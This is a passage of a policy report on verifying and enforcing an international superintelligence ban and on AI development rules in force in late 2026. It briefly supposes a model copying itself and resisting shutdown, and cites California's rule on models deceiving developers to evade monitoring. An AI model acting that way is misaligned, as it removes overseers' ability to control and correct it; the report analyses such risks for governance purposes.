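| Creation of a catastrophically dangerous model | Governments have to control use as well as training | Almost impossible |
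| Release or theft of its weights | Anyone with a few chips can run it | Almost impossible |

Most AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres, but whether a ban works depends on the absolute number of chips that governments don't track. Suppose the world had ten million H100s and governments tracked 99% of them. The other 100,000 could reach 10^24 FLOP in seven hours if someone brought them together. Smuggling adds to the untracked chips, and governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. If governments tracked all new production, the untracked stock would shrink over time, because AI chips usually last only a few years.

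Distributed training gets around the cluster limit. Sixty-three clusters of 16 H100s contain 1,008 chips, so together they could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month, or two months if slow connections halved their efficiency. The draft treaty treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, so this would be illegal, but inspectors would have to find it. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, making the permitted clusters smaller or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Frontier companies and small groups keep publishing better methods for distributed training.

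Barnett considers the threat from extra compute at inference more speculative. If a dangerous amount of inference requires many chips, it may be possible only in large data centres that inspectors already monitor.

Copied weights are the hardest to deal with. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, and 16 H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring under the treaty could hold one of these models. Ordinary training also leaves copies of a model on many chips, and no method exists for proving to a rival state that every copy of a dangerous model has been deleted. If such a model could also copy itself to new machines and resist shutdown, even extreme measures might fail. Barnett mentions a RAND report that considers such measures, including electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet.

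Barnett's ratings are judgements without probabilities, but the pattern makes sense. Governments can seize or outlast hardware, while people can copy ideas and weights for almost nothing. Barnett recommends acting early because there may be no clear sign that a point of no return is near. Tracking chips and keeping them in large data centres would cost little now and would preserve the option of a ban.

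### When models do the research

Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can automate enough AI research to produce a dangerous successor, even if the model is otherwise harmless. Such a model could improve algorithms through inference alone, so restricting human researchers would achieve much less. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models did not obviously have this ability, so their treaty focuses on training and lets people keep using current models.

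That judgement needs reconsidering because AI models can complete increasingly long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled human would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, most of them in software.

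The trend looks more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the task lengths by a factor of 2.3. Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks, and that the length of the real research tasks that models can handle inside OpenAI has grown much more slowly.

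OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some support to both sides. It estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks OpenAI's agents could complete rose from 23% to 46%, among tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% at launching them, and people remain central to the work.

METR's 11-week study of Anthropic is the evidence most relevant to a compute cap. Since October 2025, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that figure uncertain, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving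 nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. METR also found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

Anthropic had plenty of compute throughout, so this does not prove that progress would continue under a cap. Staff who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the models improved only 1.9 times as fast. Experiments may still have had to wait for chips, or the staff may have overestimated their productivity. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the coming year.

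Whether automated research could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips depends on how much progress each increase in research effort brings. In the model Epoch AI describes, the acceleration continues if these returns are above 1 and dies out if they are below it. Existing estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. A government that signed the draft treaty today should therefore assume it may also have to monitor how people use existing models, the more intrusive task that the treaty was meant to avoid.

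### How much time a crude limit buys

Compute is a rough guide to danger. Bengio and colleagues note that GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks, although OpenAI probably used less compute to train it. A cap could therefore forbid the less capable of two such models while permitting the other. Like other precursor rules, it could also catch harmless projects and miss dangerous ones, such as a small model that is good at designing viruses. Exceptions can spare the harmless projects, but regulating such a small model requires a different law.

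Supporters of a cap can accept all this and still argue that a cap would delay progress. Suppose that compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve tenfold, for a combined gain of 50×. Freezing compute leaves a gain of 10×, which on a logarithmic scale is about 59% of the previous pace. The figure would be 41% if algorithms improved 3× a year, and 72% if they improved 60×. A freeze alone would therefore slow progress noticeably but not come close to stopping it.

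The draft treaty goes further than a freeze, because it limits training runs to about 1/500 of the compute used in the largest runs of 2026. A developer who had to start again under that limit would need algorithms 500 times more efficient to match today's frontier models. That would take 5.7 years if efficiency improved 3× a year, 2.7 years at 10× and 1.5 years at 60×. If a research ban cut the pace of improvement to a third, these times would triple, to about 17, 8 and 4.5 years.

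Those figures somewhat overstate the treaty's effect, because companies would keep their current models and could train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP. That may be enough for real gains, given how much post-training matters. On the other hand, the figures leave out any slowdown in algorithmic progress caused by the cap itself.

Even an imperfect cap on training compute could plausibly provide the extra year or two that Amodei thinks safety researchers could use. The decades-long delay that Scher and colleagues have in mind would require a research ban that holds in every country with capable researchers, and models that cannot do the banned research themselves.

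## Verifying and enforcing a ban between rival states

A worldwide ban on superintelligence will last only if the United States and China each believe that the other is keeping it. Verifying compliance requires establishing both what a country is doing with the AI chips it admits to having and whether it has any others. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a country that cheats will exploit whichever is harder to check. Even perfect monitoring of every known data centre achieves little if a rival has a secret one.

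### Finding the chips

Large data centres use a lot of power, give off heat that satellites can detect, and need many people to build and run them. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100 chips. They also propose inspecting aluminium smelters, in case someone has secretly converted one into a data centre.

For smaller sites, governments would have to rely on sales records, compulsory reporting, interviews and informants. These methods work better at home, where a government can search premises and prosecute people, than on a rival's territory. The table shows what a site of each size could do. It uses the same chip speed as the earlier calculations and counts only the power the chips use.

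| H100s at the site | Power | Time to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP | Time to match the largest runs of 2026 | Could outsiders find it if nobody hid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 7 hours | 5 months | Yes |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 3 days | 4 years | Probably |
| 1,000 | 0.7 MW | 29 days | 40 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 0.07 MW | 9.5 months | 400 years | Unlikely |

A government that wants to hide a site can hide it better than the last column suggests. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce compute limits, concludes that nobody could rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. A site with 10,000 would break the treaty's limit within days but would need years to match a leading company's training run, while a site with 100,000 would need only months. The chips for the larger site would have cost about $3 billion in 2025, so the most likely builders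 are governments and a few very rich companies.

Some of the chips are already missing from official records. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough to fill the largest site in the table, though the chips are presumably spread among many buyers.

### Bringing them into declared sites

The draft treaty gives countries 120 days to put every cluster of more than 16 H100s in a declared site and submit a register of the chips. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do, but would need approval to move them. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had overseen its destruction.

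Scher and colleagues would start with the largest clusters. Monitoring would begin on the first day at sites with more than 10,000 H100s, by day 10 at those with more than 1,000, and by day 100 at those with more than 100. This order would quickly bring most of the world's AI computing power under monitoring. The smallest clusters could take two years, which would miss the treaty's own 120-day deadline and leave time to hide them.

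Governments have more practice at monitoring facilities than at any other step. The IAEA monitors over 700 nuclear facilities with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Chips that securely report their own location and use might eventually remove the need to gather chips in one place. Scher and colleagues expect such chips to take two to five years to develop, plus the time needed to replace or adapt existing ones.

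### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors can already confirm that a chip is switched off. When they cannot tell permitted work from forbidden work, the draft treaty relies on this check and keeps the chips off. The more elaborate methods are meant to avoid such a shutdown by letting companies run existing models while preventing them from training stronger ones.

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle work without the others:

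| Layer | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what each chip runs | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Needs new devices that both sides trust |
| Power meters and other sensors | Check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs new sensors and secure computers for the analysis |
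| Whistleblower programmes | Reward and protect insiders who report violations | Nearly ready; depends on how loyal insiders are to the project |
| Interviews with staff | Look for lies and inconsistencies | Nearly ready; depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Spy on suspected violators | In use; other countries cannot easily check the findings |

After 18 interviews with experts, Baker and colleagues had a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified. But they expect that cheaters could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They also considered only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, whereas the treaty would monitor clusters of 17 chips.

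*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, reaches a more optimistic conclusion from harsher assumptions. Harack and colleagues assume that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms may improve rapidly. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, which a treaty may have to cover. They rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

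Their main proposal would let a country prove what its chips did without revealing its secrets:

1. Equipment in the country's data centre computes a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, from the data and software that the chips use. The code does not reveal the data, but any later change to the data would produce a different code.
2. The country gives the codes to the inspecting state.
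3. It later sends the original data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both states built and guard together.
4. Computers there check the data against the codes and test whether the work followed the rules.
5. The inspecting state learns the result of the test but never sees the data.

Inspectors could check a random sample of the recorded work. If 1% of the work broke the rules, a sample of 300 pieces would contain at least one violation 95% of the time. If only 0.01% did, the same sample would contain none 97% of the time. This is one reason large training runs are easier to police than small experiments.

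Some leading chips can already produce such codes. The alternative is to put new equipment in the network. Harack and colleagues think this might take only months to build and install, but they say the cost and difficulty at scale are unknown. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that other experts' estimates of how soon states could rely on verification built into computing hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". It also warns that the existing chip features would probably not withstand every state's attacks.

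Verification engineering is at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies whether electrical measurements of an Nvidia H200 chip's power supply reveal what the chip is doing. A simpler option is to limit how fast chips can exchange data, because large training runs usually need much faster exchange than inference does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes that approach as relatively promising.

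All of these methods apply to chips that inspectors know about. Harack and colleagues rely on satellites and intelligence agencies to find hidden chips, so their optimism about known data centres is consistent with the gloomier findings of *How to Catch a GPU*.

### Looking for forbidden research

The draft treaty also bans some research, which is harder to detect than a large training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that might help. Eight target covert projects, 12 apply to organisations that declare themselves, five check how declared chips are used, and three are meant to stop dangerous models or knowledge from spreading. Five of the 28, including public warnings from national leaders, are not verification in the usual sense. The paper starts from the draft treaty and leaves open which research to ban.

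Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the best ways to find covert projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, offers a model for paying informants. It gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could add asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

At known AI companies, an AI reviewer could check code and alert inspectors to possible violations without showing them the rest of the code. But the company would have to prove that it had submitted all its code, and inspectors would have to trust a reviewer that might be fooled. Inspectors could also check training on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. This would not stop a secret team from discovering a better algorithm, but it would make the algorithm hard to use on the world's largest clusters.

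Other measures on the list are weaker. Signed statements from employees that no banned research is under way would take little effort, but a skilled adversary could easily fake compliance. Lie detectors are unreliable. States could model international search warrants on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but no member has ever used that right.

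A ban on AI research is hard to verify and enforce mainly because the research needs few chips. About half of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Skilled people are scarcer, with perhaps thousands or tens of thousands able to advance the frontier. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

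Automation would weaken the checks that depend on people. Suppose each member of a secret project has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 500 members, the chance that somebody reports it that year is 92%. With 50 members and AI models doing the rest of the work, the chance falls to 22%.

Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem, especially once models can do the research and a project needs only chips. He remains unsure how easily countries could verify a research ban. Models already do a growing share of AI research, so whistleblowers will probably become less useful the longer governments take to agree on a ban.

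### Who would run the agreement

The draft treaty would put the United States and China in charge as the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit others and would act only by consensus. A technical body would run the inspections and propose changes to the limits, and either government could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

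American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve any medium-sized training run in writing. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, could accept inspections without joining the agreement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

The council's power over inspections looks like a weakness. The council must approve any challenge inspection, a short-notice search of a suspicious site. Read literally, the consensus rule would let either country block a search of its own territory. Even so, Baker and colleagues note that states could treat a lack of cooperation as a sign of guilt.

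*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-seat council, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A majority could order a challenge inspection, and the host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. These rules would make cheating easier to catch, but Washington and Beijing would probably be less willing to sign a treaty that let other countries outvote them.

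Under both texts, countries that stayed out generally could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Scher and colleagues would let outsiders rent monitored chips remotely, though members could also withdraw that access. They think American and Chinese influence, backed by sanctions if necessary, would get nearly every country to join. This seems plausible for countries that depend on imported chips, but China will have less reason to join as its own chip industry improves.

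Scher and colleagues suggest that governments adopt these measures in stages. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In the second stage, they would set up secure communication channels, tell each other in confidence about their most important AI systems, and give notice of large training runs. They would then negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them before the full agreement took effect. These steps resemble earlier arms control, but the first two stages would not stop companies from training stronger models.

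### Responding to a breach

Enforcement under the draft treaty normally starts with diplomacy, sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those fail, or there is no time for them, any member may take "protective actions" against a state trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that state has signed. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. The attacker must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and the council reviews the attack afterwards. If the attacker sits on the council, it could presumably block any criticism.

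The harder it is to detect cheating, the heavier the penalty must be. In the earlier example with a 5% risk of catastrophe, a state that expected its rival to build superintelligence would hold back only if the penalty exceeded 9.5. If other states catch only half of all cheats, the penalty has to exceed 19, almost twice the value of winning the race.

An open breach leaves little time for sanctions. A country with a million H100s in its declared sites could expel the inspectors and match the largest training runs of 2026 in about two weeks. A member that withdraws is supposed to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its AI chips, but a government determined to build superintelligence would have no reason to obey.

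Scher and colleagues suggest several ways to close this gap. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips. They could also require regular approval from several countries for chips to keep working, or put important data centres in other countries. Dismantling the chips and the factories would give more warning, because a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. But it would also end many of the permitted uses the draft treaty tries to protect.

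### Sabotage, export controls and a possible trade

Some strategists think the threat of sabotage can restrain rival states without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If one state tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would disrupt the project with covert cyberattacks or, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. Each state expects this response, so each should be deterred from trying.

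This kind of deterrence needs no shared inspectors, and it lets a government that suspects a rival act when diplomacy fails. But it only discourages a state from racing ahead to dominate the others. Two rivals that advanced at the same pace might never provoke each other, and both could reach superintelligence. The threat is also strongest against large, visible sites, so it gives governments a reason to scatter and hide their chips, which makes verification harder. And bombing a data centre achieves little once someone has copied the model's weights elsewhere.

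The United States already uses export controls to limit how much computing power China can buy, but the policy has changed repeatedly. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* says Washington has allowed some sales under licence, including Nvidia's H200 chips. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Washington tightened its restrictions just before the presidents met in November.

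Export controls can slow a rival, but they do not limit the country that imposes them, and they encourage China to make its own chips. Under the draft treaty, coalition members would use export controls to deny chips to outsiders instead of to each other.

In one proposed bargain that falls between these approaches, the United States would let China buy more chips, and both countries would accept a limit on recursive self-improvement. Unlike a plain request to slow down, this would give China an immediate benefit. Baker and colleagues argue that if the United States could verify how buyers use exported chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries.

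Under this trade, the buyer could break its promise at any time and still have chips that work for years. The United States could reduce this risk by selling the chips in instalments and requiring monitoring equipment at the sites. But to verify a limit on self-improvement, inspectors would have to know what models are doing inside companies. Scher thinks a company could fairly easily screen its own models' work for banned AI research, but would find it much harder to prove to outsiders that it had screened everything. Until that changes, the United States could deliver the chips without being able to confirm that the limit was being kept.

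### Spying, power and war

Inspectors checking whether a country is complying could also learn its military and commercial secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls this the "transparency-security tradeoff" and notes that even a data centre's location can be sensitive. Neutral data centres and automatic checks are meant to limit what inspectors see, but the research ban would still involve interviews, informants and monitoring of researchers' work computers. Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression. Code review could reveal less than a human inspector would, but policing secret research still requires watching some people.

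Critics also worry that a regime controlling the world's AI chips would put too much power in a few hands. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence it could control, between one and ten people might hold that power. This is a strong reply for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it is coming, and would see the regime as surveillance to guard against an imaginary danger. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action that uses verification equipment. This would help prevent abuse by one government, but not by the main powers acting together.

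The possibility of military strikes makes false alarms more dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100 suspicious sites contains a banned project, and that intelligence analysts identify 90% of the real ones but also accuse 5% of the innocent ones. Only about 15% of the accused sites would be guilty, so a government that bombed on this evidence alone would usually hit an innocent site. Inspections would catch many of these mistakes, which is a good reason not to rely on deterrence by sabotage alone.

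Scher and colleagues argue that clear rules about force make war less likely, because potential violators know what to expect. That may be true of a small state, but the United States or China seems less likely to accept a strike on its own territory as legitimate, even though the draft treaty forbids retaliation.

Secret state projects are the hardest objection to answer. A secret project matters more under a ban because everyone else has stopped, although the ban doesn't make the project any stronger, since the same state could run one during an open race. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might have to choose between tolerating the risk of such a project and abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If governments trust their intelligence agencies to find large sites, they could probably live with that risk for a few years. For a ban lasting decades, they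 would also need to keep finding sites as the number of chips needed for a dangerous project fell.

### Where the talks stood in December 2026

Governments often discuss AI risks but are not negotiating a ban. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, with risk disclosure and independent checks, according to 10 Downing Street. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries in November to agree on a global framework within a year, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

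Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security the same month. Neither the United States nor China signed. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no common limits on risk.

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have been talking directly. When Xi Jinping visited the White House on September 24, he called for AI to remain "under human control", according to the L.A. Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). Trump had already written that both he and China wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is". That week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they were setting up a US–China AI Dialogue and that Washington had proposed a system for notifying each other.

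Xi asked for AI development under human control, which a country could claim to provide at any speed, so his words don't endorse a slowdown. Baker and colleagues noted in 2025 that Beijing had retreated from stricter safety proposals because it feared falling behind. An American official told the L.A. Times that worry about containing AI is growing in China, so China's position may change, but there is little public sign that it would accept a limit on training.

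Trump and his officials use "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). BigGo Finance reports that Trump and Xi discussed the subject in Shenzhen on November 19 without defining it, and agreed to set up "minimum guardrails". Trump also said there that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA. An American promise about superintelligence may therefore not concern the systems that a ban would cover.

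The most specific result reported from the Shenzhen meeting is an agreement between the presidents that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described it the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but VOA found no mention of it in the written statements released after the talks. Harack and colleagues expect states to have only a limited ability to verify rules on AI weapons even after five years of work, so neither government has a good way to check whether the other is keeping this promise.

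## Development rules already in force

Several governments already regulate how companies develop advanced AI, though none has banned superintelligence. As of December 2026, binding rules apply in the European Union, California and China. The United States has a formally voluntary federal scheme, and New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. None of these measures requires a developer to get permission before starting a training run of any size.

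### Who has to comply

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold as carrying systemic risk, which roughly means a danger large enough to affect the European market or public as a whole.

California and New York set the threshold ten times higher and also consider the developer's size. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers. New York adopted the same thresholds in March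 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Its RAISE Act covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state, wherever they are headquartered.

The laws also count compute differently. California's law counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning. The Commission's guidelines also count the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

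Since August 2023, China's main rule, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, has covered companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. It has no compute threshold, and it exempts companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The American federal scheme depends on how good a model is at hacking.

### The European duties

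The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. The developer must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

A Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives the details. Companies don't have to sign it, but those that do can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer writes a framework that covers at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The developer decides in advance how much risk is acceptable, tests the model, and in most cases brings in independent evaluators.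 By the time it puts the model on the European market, it must give a detailed report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The office does not have to approve the report before release.

Under the chapter, a signatory also promises to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. This is the closest any of these regimes comes to banning the development of a dangerous system, but the developer is the first to judge the risks.

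If the Commission disagrees, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers can keep a model off the European market, but the Commission could not order an American company to stop training in California.

The Act is less clear on whether it covers a model that its developer uses only internally. It exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. A recital, one of the explanatory notes that guide courts, also exempts some purely internal uses, but adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

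### California and New York

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies catastrophic risks, tests for them, secures model weights and decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

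The developer must then follow its own framework. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation.

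A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Such incidents are defined narrowly. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A loss of control must also lead to death or injury to count, unless the model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

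New York's law is similar but has a shorter reporting deadline. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, according to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. Large developers must also register with the state by January 1, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that they will have to submit quarterly summaries on internal use. A similar law in Illinois takes effect the same day and also requires independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. California regulates who may conduct AI audits but does not require developers to be audited, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

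Neither California nor New York gives an official the power to halt a model, though both states considered stricter rules. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits the ban.

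### Federal rules in the United States

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), set up a voluntary scheme. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. An early draft allowed 90 days, and companies asked for 14, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026). A model that was poor at hacking but good at designing biological viruses would apparently fall outside the order.

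The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing, and Just Security argues that it could not lawfully have done so without a statute. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that officials finished the framework in August. They had still not published it by mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026).

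Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a confidential letter telling it to deny all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by removing access for everyone. The department relaxed the controls on June 30, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

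The legal basis for this looks weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that American export rules can cover the release of technology or source code to a foreigner. But someone who types a prompt receives only an answer, not the model's weights, and the Commerce Department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside its controls. The department could reply that foreign developers can use a model's answers to train their own, but according to the essay, that is probably not enough. A company had already challenged the directive in court by June 23.

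Other developers noticed, and on June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July, Axios reported that officials had cleared a broad release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme has become voluntary "in name only". That seems a fair description of last summer. But the government's power here depends on secret letters and contested law, which makes it a poor basis for long-term safety. It also controlled who could use the models, and did not stop Anthropic from training others.

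Developers have also made commitments to the US government that no statute requires. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in letting the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that on December 3, signatories of a White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31.

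Federal law has not pre-empted, or overridden, the state laws, but the administration has tried to change that. In December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to pre-empt them, arguing that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state laws.

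None of these is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026), and Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law as of early December (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Federal pressure can still change state law. Colorado replaced its AI act with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so a single act of Congress could remove its duties.

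### China's approach

In China, a company whose public AI service could influence opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, a chatbot cannot launch publicly until the regulator accepts the filing. China is the only one of these jurisdictions where developers routinely have to wait for an official decision before release.

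The tests mostly concern content. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions on topics such as political content, discrimination and privacy. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. If a company breaks the Interim Measures and does not correct the violation, officials can suspend its service. But the Measures do not apply to a company that builds a powerful model and does not offer it to the public.

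The table sets the five regimes side by side:

| | EU | California | New York (from January 1, 2027) | US federal order | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above 10^25 FLOP, or designated ones | Models above 10^26; most duties need revenue above $500 million | As in California | Models good at hacking | Services for the public |
| Before training | Notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will qualify | Have a framework | Have a framework and register | Nothing | Follow rules on training data |
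| Before internal use | Disputed | Follow the framework; send summaries afterwards | Much the same | Nothing | Nothing |
| Before release | Test, reduce risks and report | Publish a report by release day | Publish a report by release day | Optional access for up to 30 days | Security assessment and filing |
| After an incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | Nothing | 4 hours for larger cybersecurity incidents, 1 hour for critical infrastructure |
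| Largest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | None | Set by other laws |
| Power to stop a model | Yes, in the EU market | No | No | Not under the order | Yes, for public services |

### One training run, from approval to incident

Suppose an established Californian developer has $10 billion in yearly revenue, has signed the Code of Practice and already publishes a framework. On December 7, 2026, it approves a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 30 times the European threshold and three times the Californian one. The run uses 100,000 H100 chips and, at the speed assumed earlier, takes 87 days.

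| Date | What happens | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| December 7 | Managers approve the run | Notify the Commission by December 21 |
| December 14 | Training starts | Nothing new |
| December 17 | The run passes 10^25 FLOP | Nothing new |
| January 1 | New York's law takes effect | Register and publish a framework that meets its terms |
| January 12 | The run passes 10^26 FLOP | Nothing new |
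| January 18 | Four weeks have passed since the notice to the Commission | Have its European framework confirmed by now, and send it to the AI Office within five business days |
| March 11 | Training ends | Nothing new |
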